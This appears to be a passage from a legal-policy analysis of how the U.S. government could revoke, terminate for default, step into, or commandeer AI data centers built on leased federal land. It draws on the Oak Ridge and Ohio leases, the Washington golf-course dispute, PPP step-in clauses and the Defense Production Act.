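Even a small risk of this raises the cost of borrowing. If the lender expects a 1 percent chance of revocation each year and would recover nothing, it has to charge about 7.1 percent instead of 6 percent to earn the same expected return (1.06 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.071). On a $5 billion loan, that adds roughly $54 million in interest in the first year. Over 20 years, the chance of revocation is about 18 percent.

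These figures overstate the loss in one respect, since the lender would probably recover something from the chips or a guarantor. But a lender that normally finances low-risk property may refuse the loan instead of charging more for it.

The developer can try to reduce the risk by negotiating for a short list of grounds for revocation, a notice period long enough to move the chips, and a payment that at least covers the debt. The payment is the hardest to secure, because federal officials generally cannot commit money that Congress has not appropriated. In an Oak Ridge lease, for example, the U.S. Department of Energy made any payment it might owe subject to the availability of funds. A lender may put little value on a promise that depends on a future vote in Congress.

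The same solicitation aims for a lease that both minimizes risk to the government and follows best commercial practice. Those aims conflict on early termination. Private landlords who want their tenants to be able to borrow generally give up the right to end a ground lease without a default, but an agency that wants to minimize its risk will try to keep that right.

A federal loan guarantee could reassure lenders. According to the Oak Ridge solicitation, the department's loan program can support a project on leased federal land if the tenant pays fair market value entirely in cash and the money goes to the Treasury. The department could still revoke the lease after guaranteeing the loan, but doing so would be much more expensive because the government could end up repaying the lender.

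The government can also pay a tenant to leave. In discussing the Ohio campus, Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* notes that the Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers billions of dollars to give up their leases.

### Leases the agency had no power to grant

A tenant can lose a lease that has no revocation clause if the agency lacked the power to sign it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurer had accepted farmers' applications to insure their wheat, although its regulations excluded wheat sown on land where an earlier crop had failed. When drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay, because anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that an official has exceeded his authority.

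Veterans have challenged leases of federal land in West Los Angeles by arguing that the agency exceeded its authority. Donors gave the land in 1888 for a home for disabled veterans, and it is now a medical campus of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA relied on a statute that let it share health-care resources when it allowed outsiders to use parts of the campus for purposes such as a hotel laundry, storage for film sets and the baseball stadium of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In *Valentini v. Shinseki* (2013), a federal district court found that the agreements it reviewed had nothing to do with health care and held that the VA had no authority to make them.

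Congress responded in 2016 with a statute specifically for the campus that allowed several kinds of lease, including leases for services that principally benefit veterans and their families. The VA made new agreements, and veterans sued again in *Powers v. McDonough*. After a trial in 2024, a district judge held that the leases for UCLA's stadium and a private school's sports facilities, among others, were unlawful. Within weeks, UCLA's team temporarily lost access to its stadium. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld much of the judgment but reversed part of it.

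The veterans who brought these cases were not parties to the leases. A neighbor or an environmental group that could show harm from the lease might try the same approach against a data center. The tenant could then lose the site even if it and the agency both wanted the lease to continue.

On military land, a challenger would look for a missing determination or a rent below fair market value. Section 2667 also requires the secretary to choose the tenant competitively if the lease lasts more than a year, unless the secretary determines that the lease serves a public interest and that competition is unobtainable or incompatible with that interest. If the secretary followed these steps, the challenge would be difficult. The VA had legal trouble because its statutes restricted the land to particular purposes, first health care and then services for veterans. The only purpose section 2667 requires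 is the national defense or the public interest, which a data center could plausibly serve.

The Hall Amendment's limits on the type of site and the length of the first term are more specific. If DOE had granted a 20-year head lease under that authority without structuring the second decade as a renewal, the later years of the lease could be challenged, and so could OpenAI's sublease on the federal parcel.

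In *John Reiner & Co. v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims held that a court should treat a federal contract as void only if it is plainly illegal. A technical defect in a determination might not be enough to void a lease, particularly if the tenant had already built on the site with the agency's approval.

An administration that wanted to remove a tenant could itself argue that its own agency had granted the lease unlawfully. It would need neither a breach nor a revocation clause, but it would have to convince a court. If it won, other tenants with leases under the same statute, including companies it wanted to keep, would find it harder to borrow.

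## Default: how a breach becomes an eviction

If a lease has no revocation clause, the government can still end it early when the tenant breaks a term and fails to fix the breach in time. This is the cheapest way for the government to recover the land, because a landlord generally owes nothing to a tenant that loses its lease through its own default. But the government has to identify a term that the tenant broke, and a developer with billions of dollars in a building will dispute the alleged breach.

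The default clauses in the draft Oak Ridge lease, the Army's sample lease and the signed Ohio lease remain unconfirmed, although the two solicitations list many of the tenant's duties. The best public guide to the procedure is the National Park Service's *Lease* (2020), under which the agency, part of the Interior Department, leased Washington's three public golf courses for 50 years to a nonprofit called National Links Trust. The lease covers the steps from notice to surrender, and the government used it in 2025 to remove the tenant. Lenders to a data center would probably insist on more lenient terms.

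### Which breaches are easy to prove

Some breaches are easy to prove, such as late rent or lapsed insurance. At Oak Ridge, the U.S. Department of Energy also requires its written approval before the tenant sublets or pledges the lease to a lender, so the documents alone would prove a breach. The tenant must also correct its disclosures about foreign connections within 15 business days of learning that they are out of date. The department could easily prove that the tenant reported a foreign investor late, even if it might struggle to prove that the investor was dangerous.

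Construction deadlines are often less simple than they look. Under the golf lease, the Park Service may terminate if the tenant fails to finish a material part of its initial improvements on schedule. The schedule binds the tenant only once the Park Service has approved the plans. The tenant gets extra time for delays the government causes, except those from the "rightful exercise" of its approval rights as landlord. If an agency takes a year to review plans, the two sides can argue over whether it was careful or obstructive.

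Other duties give the government much more discretion. The Oak Ridge solicitation requires the tenant's use to be compatible with the site's mission and prohibits activities that adversely affect site security. The agency that runs the site has the most say over what these terms mean, and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on security. To address foreign influence, the department can order a company or person off the project before it resorts to ending the lease. SB Energy's Japanese parent would not by itself be a problem under such a clause. Federal research-security law defines the countries of concern as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any others the State Department adds.

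The broadest duty is to obey the law. The U.S. Army requires its data center tenants to comply with all applicable federal, state and local laws, as amended from time to time. A large data center needs permits for backup generators, wastewater and much else, so minor violations are likely over 50 years. The duty also covers future laws. If Congress passed a statute on the security of frontier models, a violation inside the building could breach the lease, and the government could threaten eviction on top of the statute's penalties.

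The golf lease allows termination for breach of "any of the terms and conditions", with no requirement that the breach be serious. Courts are reluctant to end a valuable lease over a trivial breach, so one late form would probably not be enough. But the lease lets the Park Service accept rent for years without giving up its right to act on an existing breach. An agency with a similar clause could ignore small breaches until it had some other reason to want the tenant out.

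| Alleged breach | What the government would have to show | How the tenant could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid rent | The payment record | Pay |
| Lapsed insurance | No policy in force | Buy new cover |
| Sublease or loan without consent | A signed deal and no approval | Get consent or undo the deal |
| Missed construction date | An approved schedule and a delay with no valid excuse | Finish the work |
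| Violation of law | The violation, and probably that it was serious | Comply, perhaps after obtaining a permit |
| Conflict with the site's mission or security | Mostly the agency's own judgment | Satisfy the agency |
| Foreign influence | The agency's own review | Remove the investor, supplier or partner |

### Notice and time to cure

Before terminating the golf lease, the Park Service had to give written notice that it would do so unless the tenant cured the default. The tenant had at least 30 days to pay overdue money and 45 days to cure anything else. If a non-monetary default took more than 45 days to cure, the lease continued as long as the tenant started within that period and worked diligently until it finished. The Park Service decided whether the tenant needed longer and was working diligently, but it had to decide reasonably.

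A data center operator would depend heavily on that extension. It could pay a bill in 30 days, but replacing a cooling system or getting an air permit could take many months. An agency that wanted the site back could insist that 45 days was enough, or that the tenant was working too slowly, and the tenant would have to show that the agency's position was unreasonable.

Once the cure period has passed, the golf lease also lets the Park Service enter the property, correct the default itself and charge the tenant for the work. It can act with little or no notice in an emergency or to protect its interest in the property. This right covers correcting a default, so it would be a weak basis for running the tenant's business.

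A tenant short of money could file for bankruptcy before the lease ended. The filing automatically stops most landlords from terminating the lease or retaking the property, which gives the tenant time to decide whether to keep the lease. To keep it, the tenant must cure its past defaults and show that it can perform in future. The golf lease lists bankruptcy as a reason for termination, but bankruptcy law generally prevents landlords from enforcing such clauses. A filing normally cannot revive a lease that the landlord has already validly terminated.

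### The lender's right to rescue the lease

The lender may have more to lose than the developer. In the earlier example of a $5 billion loan, the developer still owed about $4.2 billion after five years. If the developer then missed a $10 million rent payment, the lender would almost certainly pay the rent to protect its collateral.

Commercial ground leases normally give the tenant's lender a chance to fix a default. The landlord must send the lender a copy of any default notice and give it extra time after the tenant's cure period ends, often 30 to 60 days. The lender gets longer if it first has to foreclose to gain control of the building. If the lease ends anyway, the lender can demand a new one on the same terms for the remaining years.

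The golf lease gives lenders much less protection. The Park Service sends default notices only to the tenant, and the lease's default clause gives a lender no separate time to cure. The tenant needs permission to mortgage the lease. A lender that forecloses can take over the tenant's duties or propose a replacement for the Park Service to approve, but this doesn't help if the lease has already ended.

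At Oak Ridge, the tenant would need the department's approval to pledge the lease or the project's cash flow, and a lender could then make cure rights a condition of the loan. The solicitation also bars the tenant from linking the lease to other agreements, without consent, so that a default on one counts as a default on another. This keeps problems elsewhere in the developer's business from putting the federal lease in default.

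Where a lender has these rights, eviction over unpaid rent is very unlikely. The lender can also renew the insurance and may be able to finish a building that is behind schedule. But it cannot resolve a dispute over security or foreign ownership by paying money, so those disputes are the more realistic threats to a well-financed project. Lenders commonly ask landlords to disregard breaches personal to the old tenant once a new operator takes over. An agency could reasonably agree to disregard a foreign ownership breach if it had the right to vet the new operator.

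### When the frontier developer is a subtenant

Without a non-disturbance agreement, OpenAI could lose its building on the federal parcel in Ohio if the SB Energy affiliate broke the head lease. Under terms like those of the golf lease, the government would not have to warn OpenAI of the default, so OpenAI might learn of it only after the time to cure it had passed. OpenAI would also have no right to enforce the head lease. It could sue the affiliate, its landlord, but the affiliate would just have lost one of its main assets.

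The subtenant can also cause the default. A head tenant is usually responsible for what happens on the site, so a security failure by OpenAI could put the SB Energy affiliate in breach. The affiliate might then have to evict OpenAI to save its own lease, so the government could remove a frontier developer from a building without ending the head lease.

If the department promised non-disturbance and the head lease then ended, it would become OpenAI's direct landlord and could inherit the previous landlord's duties for the rest of a 20-year sublease. An agency that meant only to rent out land may not want responsibility for a working building. The department could instead give OpenAI notice of any default and time to cure it, or let the lender take a new head lease and keep the sublease in place.

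The government does seek this kind of protection when it is the tenant. GSA's *General Clauses* (2025), which the agency uses when it rents property from private owners, include a clause headed "Subordination, Non-Disturbance and Attornment". It is designed to let the government stay if the landlord's lender forecloses.

### Emptying and clearing the site

Termination ends the tenant's right to stay. If the tenant refuses to leave, the government can sue for possession in federal district court. On a military base, it can also apply pressure faster because the commander controls the gates. Section 1382 of title 18 makes it a crime for a person to return to a base after the commander has ordered them to stay out. Without access, the tenant might run a cluster remotely for a while, but it could not replace failed parts. If the termination was invalid, the tenant would still have a contractual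 right to enter and would need a court to enforce it quickly.

The tenant's right to take equipment depends on how the lease classifies it. The golf lease requires the tenant to remove its personal property, defined as anything not permanently attached to the premises, and to leave fixtures behind in good condition. Under that definition, servers that slide out of racks are personal property, while pipes and power equipment built into the structure are probably fixtures. Liquid-cooled racks connected to those pipes and power equipment are harder to classify, so a company that finances chips would want the lease to list the racks as removable and the landlord to confirm this in writing.

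Time could be a bigger problem than ownership. The golf lease requires the tenant to remove its property by the termination date, so if the government terminates with immediate effect, the tenant has no time to do it. Suppose a building contains 2,500 racks and crews can drain, disconnect and load 25 a day. Removing them would take 100 days, more than twice the 45-day cure period, so the tenant would have to start dismantling its cluster while it was still trying to save the lease.

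The tenant may then have to pay to clear the land, unless the government chooses to keep the buildings. The Oak Ridge restoration requirements seem to be written for a lease that runs its full term. At one site, the tenant must finish decommissioning at least 24 months before the lease ends, which is impossible if the lease ends suddenly for default. At the other, the work would happen in the 24 months after the lease ends. The Army expects restoration before a lease expires, which also fits a planned departure better than an eviction.

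An evicted company may be unable to pay for demolition, particularly if the developer set it up to hold just one project. The department would require a decommissioning bond, under which a third party covers the cost if the tenant does not. For the first Oak Ridge site, one provision requires the bond five years before the lease ends, while another requires payment or a bond before construction starts. If the final lease used the later deadline, taxpayers could have to pay for demolition after an early default.

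### The Washington golf courses

National Links Trust took over the East Potomac, Langston and Rock Creek golf courses in 2020. It agreed to operate and renovate them and to pay 16 percent of gross revenue as rent. It could recover approved construction costs by paying less rent, but it had no claim to any unrecovered balance if the lease ended early.

On October 29, 2025, the Interior Department sent the trust a default notice. The department said it gave the trust 45 days to produce a plan to cure its defaults, according to the Washington Examiner's *Interior Department paves way for possible Trump DC golf course renovation*. E&E News' *Trump picks fight over National Park Service public golf courses* described the notice as a complaint about how long the renovations were taking. Washington Post coverage quoted on the trust's website reported that the notice listed no violations and no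 way to resolve them. These accounts are compatible if the department complained about slow progress without naming a particular duty or deadline.

The 45 days ended on December 13. On December 30 the department terminated the lease, effective immediately, saying that the trust had not made the required capital improvements or offered a satisfactory plan. The trust denied being in default. In its *Statement on lease termination*, National Links Trust said it had met all its obligations, invested more than $8.5 million and spent five years getting through federal permitting. It agreed to keep the courses open for the time being, but construction at Rock Creek stopped and the contractor began to leave.

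Four senators challenged the termination in a January 2026 letter, arguing that the lease required the notice to identify specific violations (Office of Senator Alsobrooks, 2026). The default clause does not expressly require this, but a tenant can hardly cure a breach that nobody has identified, so a court might well have agreed. The trust could also have argued that its work at Rock Creek showed diligence. The government's best argument was that the trust had started only one of three major renovations after five years. Whether that was a default depended on the schedule the Park Service had approved and on who had caused the delay.

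No court appears to have decided the point, because the two sides settled. On May 8, 2026, the department announced that the trust would get a new long-term lease for Langston and Rock Creek and would run East Potomac until renovation work began, according to the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026). The trust signed the 50-year lease on October 28. Its announcement, published by the Washington blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) in *National Links Trust announces long term lease*, gave November 15 as the latest date it would leave East Potomac. The new lease is hard to reconcile with the government considering the trust an unfit tenant, though it does not prove that the default was false.

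The DC Preservation League and two residents brought the lawsuit over East Potomac, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *Legal Challenge Brought Against Effort by Trump-Vance Administration to Stymie Public Access* (2026). They rely partly on the law that created the park for public recreation, Fortune (2026) reported. In October, park crews cut down more than 400 trees. Judge Ana Reyes issued a preliminary injunction on October 26, and the government then acknowledged that President Trump had directed the course to close by November 15. She also opened an inquiry into whether officials had misled the court but had made no such finding, according to Public Trust Tracker's *East Potomac golf course* (2026).

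On November 14 Reyes temporarily barred the government from closing the park or the course. Inquisitr's *Judge Ana Reyes pauses Trump's 15-month East Potomac golf course closure* (2026) reported that the order ran through November 28 and did not require the government to manage either. Golf Digest's *One of America’s great munys is now a ghost course* (2026) reported that golfers were using beer cans on branches as flagsticks. Whether the course has stayed open since November 28 is unconfirmed.

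The trust stayed at East Potomac by agreement for about ten months after a termination that was supposed to take effect immediately, but its renovation work stopped at once. A data center developer's work could also stop well before an eviction, because its lenders would probably stop releasing construction money as soon as the government declared the lease over.

### If the tenant was not in default

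In a procurement contract, wrongly terminating for default costs the government fairly little. The standard default clause for fixed-price supplies and services treats an unjustified default termination as a termination for convenience, so the government does not owe the contractor's expected profit on the remaining work. The Federal Circuit held in *Lisbon Contractors v. United States* (1987) that the government must prove the default.

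A breach may not justify a default termination if the agency acted for another reason. In *Schlesinger v. United States* (1968), a Navy supplier was late, but the Navy had ended the contract because of pressure from a Senate investigation. The Court of Claims rejected the default termination and treated it as a termination for convenience. A data center tenant could make the same argument if an agency used a minor breach as a pretext for ending its lease over a political dispute. A court might not extend the rule to a lease, because under ordinary contract law a party with a valid right to terminate can usually exercise it whatever its motive.

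The default section of the golf lease contains no conversion clause, and the government has no general right to terminate a lease for convenience. If the government wrongly declares a default, it has itself broken the lease and may owe damages. The Park Service could have cited the term denying compensation for unrecovered construction costs, but the trust could have replied that this term applied only to a valid termination. The government might also have cited the lease's general waiver of claims, which covers losses from the landlord's "rightful exercise" of its rights and from actions that law or policy requires to manage and protect the parks' resources and visitors. A termination without a real default would be hard to fit into either category.

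A tenant wrongly declared in default is in a much worse position if the government could have revoked the lease anyway. The government would argue that its mistake cost the tenant little, because it could lawfully have ended the lease the same day. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *College Point Boat*, where the government relied on a right to cancel that it had not used at the time. Leases of military land contain a right of revocation unless the secretary chose to omit it, so a tenant there might prove that it never defaulted and still recover little. A Department of Energy tenant whose lease has no revocation clause would have a much stronger claim.

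## Step-in rights: operating the facility under a contract

Revocation and default can return the land to the government, but they don't give it a working data center, as a step-in right might. A step-in right is a contract clause that lets one party operate the other's facility after a defined event, such as a safety emergency, and later requires it to hand the facility back. The lease continues throughout, and the buildings and equipment keep the same owners.

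With a step-in right, the company consents to a takeover when it signs the contract, so later disputes are mostly about whether the event that triggers the right has happened and how much the clause allows. An eviction removes the tenant and usually its equipment. A seizure rests on a statute and does not need the owner's consent. In a purchase, the owner agrees to sell, as in the Interior Department's buyouts of offshore wind leases, although Latitude Media reported that state attorneys general and members of Congress say the department had no real authority for them.

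### Origins in public-private partnerships

Step-in rights come from project finance, in which lenders fund a single road, power station or hospital and expect repayment from its income alone. In a public-private partnership (PPP), a company builds the facility and runs it for a public authority, often for 25 years or more. If the company fails, the public could lose the service and the lenders could lose the income that repays them, so both want a way to keep the facility running without ending the contract.

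The UK developed detailed terms for government step-in under the Private Finance Initiative, through which companies built and maintained hospitals, schools and prisons. The 2007 edition of the Treasury's standard contract has separate provisions for step-in by the public authority and by the lenders. The Treasury announced in 2018 that it would sign no more of these deals, but many existing contracts still have years to run.

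International guidance covered the lenders' step-in right before the authority's. The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2017) has a chapter on the lenders' right, and the 2019 revision added one on the authority's. According to *2019 Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions*, a note from PPIAF, which funded the revision, the first edition concentrated on eight provisions that a project needs to attract financing. Lenders insist on being able to rescue a project themselves but are less keen on the government taking it over.

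### The parts of a step-in clause

The trigger is the event that allows the step-in. Under the UK Treasury's wording, the authority may step in if it reasonably believes that there is a serious risk to people, property or the environment, or that it must act to carry out a statutory duty, even if the company is not at fault. The UK government's model contract for outsourced services, including IT, adds emergencies and serious failures in performance to these triggers.

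An agency might list a foreign intrusion into the computing cluster, or a fault that endangers a neighboring military base, as a trigger for step-in rights. The operator's bankruptcy would be a risky trigger, since the filing would probably bar the agency from taking control of the operator's property without the court's permission. A trigger as broad as "national security" would worry lenders almost as much as a right to revoke the lease at any time.

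The authority then sends a notice describing the action it plans, the reason, the start date and how long it expects to stay. The action has to match the reason. A failed cooling system that endangers people would justify taking over the cooling, but not using the chips for the authority's own work. Step-in clauses exist to keep the original service going for the people who rely on it, so an agency that wants to run its own jobs on a commercial cluster needs a much broader clause than usual.

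A step-in normally lasts until the authority has dealt with the problem. An operator would also want a fixed time limit, because a takeover with no end date is close to an eviction.

Under the Treasury's contract, the authority keeps paying the company the usual fee for the service. If the company's breach caused the step-in, the authority subtracts what it spent on stepping in. With a monthly fee of £2 million and step-in costs of £300,000, a company in breach would receive £1.7 million.

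This formula does not work for a ground lease, because the landlord pays no fee. Suspending the rent would barely compensate the tenant. If the rent is $6 million a year, one month's suspension is worth $500,000, a tiny fraction of what a large cluster can earn in that time. The clause would need to set its own price for the government's use of the facility, apart from any compensation the Constitution might require for temporary use. On military land, the $500,000 limit on annual payments in section 2667 might force the Army to put that price in a separate contract.

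The contract also has to deal with damage. An authority typically excuses the operator from duties that the step-in prevents it from performing, and pays for harm its staff cause through carelessness. A federal agency would find it hard to promise more, because the Anti-Deficiency Act generally bars open-ended promises to cover another party's losses. The agency could promise to cover losses up to a fixed amount, but a developer with billions of dollars of chips in the building may not accept that.

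Handing the facility back is called step-out. The UK's model services contract requires a notice and a plan for returning control. At a data center, the plan would cover erasing the agency's data, changing the passwords and checking the equipment against a record that both sides made at the start.

### Lenders, direct agreements and subtenants

A public authority steps in to protect a service. A lender steps in to save the contract that repays its loan, which is also the purpose of the cure rights that lenders get in commercial ground leases. But the lender has no contract with the authority, so it needs the authority's promise to wait. The authority, the project company and the lender put that promise in a direct agreement, which typically works like this:

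1. Before the authority terminates the contract, it notifies the lender and waits for an agreed period.
2. The lender can appoint a representative, who takes on the company's duties alongside it and follows a plan to fix the default.
3. While the representative keeps to the plan, the authority cannot terminate for the old default.
4. The lender can withdraw, or transfer the contract for good to a new company that the authority approves.

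Direct agreements generally leave the authority free to handle an emergency even while the lender's representative is in charge. If a fire threatened a neighboring base, for example, the authority could act the same day. But if the operator had only stopped paying rent, the authority would have to give the lender a chance to rescue the contract before ending it.

Lenders can accept this order in a PPP partly because the authority keeps paying its fee during a step-in. A lender to a data center on leased land would have no such fee, so it would probably ask the government to cover the loan payments or to limit the step-in to a few days.

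A step-in clause also binds only the companies that agree to it. In Ohio, the Department of Energy's tenant cannot sign away rights over chips and model weights that belong to others. To operate the cluster under a contract, the department would also need agreement from OpenAI and probably from whoever finances the chips.

### What the federal documents contain

Under the Oak Ridge solicitation, the U.S. Department of Energy could enter the site at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, without paying the tenant, accepting liability or reducing the rent. The tenant could not use a fence to keep officials from entering without prior notice in an emergency.

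However, officials could enter only for purposes "not inconsistent with" the tenant's permitted use. I think a court would probably reject the argument that this lets the government run the site because the permitted use is a data center. The clause protects the tenant's own use, and officials who shut the tenant out of its servers would be interfering with that use. The clause fits entry by firefighters and inspectors much better than entry by a team sent to operate the computers.

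The department may also require the tenant to make reasonable changes to its activities to accommodate new or altered government facilities and programs. This could cover construction schedules or road access, but it would be hard to argue that handing over the cluster is a reasonable change. The solicitation aims in part to find ways to support the laboratory's computing needs from as early as October 2028, but it does not commit the department to buying computing or the tenant to supplying it. Whether the draft ground lease goes further is unconfirmed, as are the access terms of the signed Ohio lease.

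The military's clearest priority rights are over electricity. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) requires that the Air Force have first refusal on any on-site power generation and does not limit this to emergencies. The department's answers to common questions describe a narrower right that applies during a grid outage. A right of first refusal normally lets its holder buy before anyone else. It does not let the Air Force run the plant or take the power for free, and the Air Force expects to negotiate any purchase separately.

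The Air Force would also try to move the base fence so that a data center has its own entrance. This would be convenient for the tenant's staff but would weaken the commander's ability to pressure the tenant by closing the gate.

In June 2026 the Army offered land at seven installations for power plants. The plants would normally sell their electricity to outside customers, and would support the base during any grid outage longer than four hours. By September the Army had conditionally chosen three developers for six of the sites (Patel 2026, *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*).

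The Army's November 2026 offer of land at nine more bases is stricter. The developer must be able to restore the base's power within one hour of an outage and keep it on for at least 14 days in a row, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). The Army prefers a combined power plant and data center but will not consider a data center alone. The leases would run for 25 years with a possible extension, according to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026).

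This requirement could reduce a cluster's power without shutting it down. Suppose the plant produces 300 megawatts, the data center uses 290 and the base needs 40. During an outage, the data center would get 260 megawatts, about 10 percent less than it normally uses. The developer would have to reduce its computing during outages or build a larger plant.

Among data centers, the Army most prefers hardened, physically isolated campuses that meet the standards for Top Secret work. A step-in would be much easier at such a site because the government would probably be the main customer and the staff would already have security clearances. The Army's second preference is for large AI and high-performance computing facilities, which would suit a frontier developer better.

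The FAR's default clause for fixed-price construction contracts gives the government a takeover right. If a builder falls too far behind, the government can end the builder's right to continue, then finish the job itself, using whatever materials, appliances and "plant" (construction machinery such as cranes) it needs from the site. The builder and its surety, the company that guarantees the job, are liable for the extra cost.

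An agency could use that clause to finish a data center it had ordered for itself, but not one that a tenant is building on leased land. The clause covers only finishing a building, so it would not let the agency run one.

| Document | When the right applies | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge solicitation | Emergency | Entry without notice, for purposes consistent with the tenant's use |
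| Air Force papers for five bases | Grid outage, or possibly at any time | First refusal on power from an on-site plant, at a price still to be negotiated |
| Army power-plant offer, June 2026 | Grid outage of more than four hours | Backup power for the base |
| Army offer, November 2026 | Grid outage | Power within one hour, for at least 14 days |
| FAR construction default clause | Serious delay by a government builder | The right to finish the work with what is on the site |

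None of these terms lets the government operate a tenant's cluster. The Army could still ask for such a term at Fort Bliss and Dugway, where neither lease was final as of late November, according to WHMI, a Michigan radio station carrying a Fox report. So far, the Army has asked data center bidders for a plan to deal with cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. The Army would learn from the plan how the operator controls access to its systems, but would not gain access itself.

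### Four degrees of control over a cluster

The simplest form of control is cutting the power, which takes a few electricians or an instruction to the utility. The computing stops once the batteries and backup generators run out. But the landlord may not have the right to do even this. The tenant may own the substations, and deliberately cutting off a tenant's electricity would probably breach the lease.

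The government sometimes has more influence because it also has a role in the utility supply. At Oak Ridge, the U.S. Department of Energy would grant easements directly to the companies supplying electricity, gas, water and communications. In Ohio, the government may own the gas plant. Its power to cut supply would depend on the terms of the easement or electricity contract.

Holding the hardware means keeping the developer from using or removing it. The government would need guards, and technicians to maintain the cooling and electrical systems if it wanted the chips to stay in good condition, but it would not need to log in to anything. However, a right to enter the land does not include a right to keep someone else's chips, and the government would learn very little from holding them if the stored data were encrypted.

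Running jobs is much harder. A large cluster depends on software that divides work among thousands of chips and moves it when parts fail. The agency would need administrators who know that software and passwords that the operator controls. If the operator withheld the passwords, the agency might have to erase the machines and install its own software. Software licenses often cover only the named customer, and equipment suppliers may provide repairs and updates only to the company that signed the support contract.

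Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If the building has 20 such positions, the agency needs 84 people before it allows for holidays or illness. The operator already employs these workers, so a workable step-in clause would require it to keep them in place, although the clause could not force individual employees to stay.

To use the developer's own models, the government would also need the weights, the keys to decrypt them, and a license for the code that runs them. It would want help from some of the developer's researchers, who know which safeguards have to run alongside the models.

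| Degree of control | Staff | Software licenses | Encryption keys | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | A few electricians, or the utility | None | None | None |
| Holding the hardware | Guards and building technicians | Perhaps for building controls | None | None |
| Running the agency's jobs | Cluster administrators, around the clock | For cluster software and support | Operator's passwords, or a full reinstallation | The agency's own, if it is running a model |
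| Using the developer's models | Administrators and some of the developer's researchers | All of the above, plus the developer's code and models | Keys to the weights | The developer's |

A ground lease is an agreement about land, so it provides almost nothing in this table, but a contract could provide more. Software customers sometimes use escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the source code and releases it if the supplier fails. An agency could ask for the same arrangement for model weights and keys. The developer would object that every extra copy gives thieves another target. The copy would also go out of date whenever the developer trained a better model.

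An agency that just wants to use the developer's models can buy access to them, which is simpler than operating the facility. The developer then keeps the weights and provides the staff.

### A 30-day step-in

Suppose a building has 2,500 racks of 72 chips each, or 180,000 chips in all. An agency buys some of its computing there under a contract with a broad step-in clause. The clause lets the agency take over the whole cluster for 30 days and run its own work if an intrusion stops the service. OpenAI or another developer has signed the clause, the lenders have consented, and the operator's staff must help.

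The agency gives notice and enters on day 1. For the first three days, both sides record the condition of the equipment while the developer saves its training run and removes its weights. From day 4 to day 10, the administrators cut off the intruder's access, install clean software, set up accounts for the agency and test the system. The agency runs its work from day 11 to day 26. In the last four days, it erases its data and hands back control.

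That leaves 16 useful days out of 30. If the clause sets a price of $3 per chip-hour, the agency pays about $13 million a day, or $389 million for the 30 days. Each useful chip-hour then costs $5.63, nearly double the stated rate. A longer step-in would cost less per useful chip-hour, about $3.55 over 90 days with the same 14 days of preparation and handover.

The developer's losses would continue after day 30, because it would have to reload its work and check that nobody had tampered with the machines. If that took a week, the lost computing would be worth another $91 million at the same price. A developer would want the clause to cover this loss, and an agency that had budgeted for 30 days could easily overlook it.

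For most purposes, a priority-use clause in its compute contract would serve the agency better than step-in rights. The operator would move the agency's jobs to the front of the queue and keep running the cluster itself. The work could start within hours if the agency had prepared it, and nobody would have to hand over passwords or transfer licenses.

A priority-use clause works only if the operator is able and willing to perform. A step-in right is useful mainly because the operator might refuse or collapse. But an operator that refuses to run the agency's jobs may also refuse to share its passwords or lend its staff, and without those the agency could spend much of the 30 days getting the cluster to work.

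## Emergency powers that need no lease clause

A few federal statutes let the government give orders to a data center's operator, or take possession of the building, even if no contract provides for it. They apply on private land too, so in Ohio they could reach the whole campus, not only the 189 acres the Department of Energy leases out. The statute the government uses most often only lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'. The statutes that allow a takeover are older, and Congress wrote them mainly for factories, mines and communications networks.

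### Orders for priority service

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before any other, if he considers that necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. In an analysis of the government's dispute with Anthropic, the legal publication Lawfare compares this to jumping a queue, because the government gets the same AI service as everyone else but gets it first.

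The regulations generally allow a company to refuse these orders when they are for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that trains its own models on a cluster and never rents out the chips could rely on this exception if an agency ordered raw computing time. It would have a much weaker case for refusing access to models it already sells.

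Title I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Under the regulations, an official can direct a company to divert a facility to a different purpose. An agency might therefore order OpenAI to pause a training run and give a month of computing to a defense project. This would resemble a step-in, except that OpenAI would keep possession and its own staff would run the jobs. A court would have few precedents, because the government has rarely used allocation since the Cold War, though it did use it in 2020 to restrict exports of masks and other protective equipment.

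Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that the Act covers AI chips and cloud computing. He points out that in 2003 Congress added the protection of critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems, to the Act's definition of national defense. He proposes that the government buy chips for a public cloud, partly by going ahead of other buyers. A developer whose building is still empty, as the Ohio buildings will be for some time, would have to wait for its chips if an agency's order took priority at Nvidia.

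Dodge reads Title I as requiring the president to find that a material is scarce and essential, and that the government cannot meet defense needs without causing hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the requirement the same way. But the statute requires those findings only for controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so an agency that ordered time on one cluster would probably not need them.

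Title III of the Act lets the president buy industrial resources, including services, rather than compel companies to provide them. The money comes from a fund whose unspent balance Congress caps at $750 million. At $3 per chip-hour, $750 million would pay for about 58 days' use of the 180,000-chip building in the earlier example.

The Act no longer lets the government take property from a company that refuses. Title II once allowed it to requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to order compliance.

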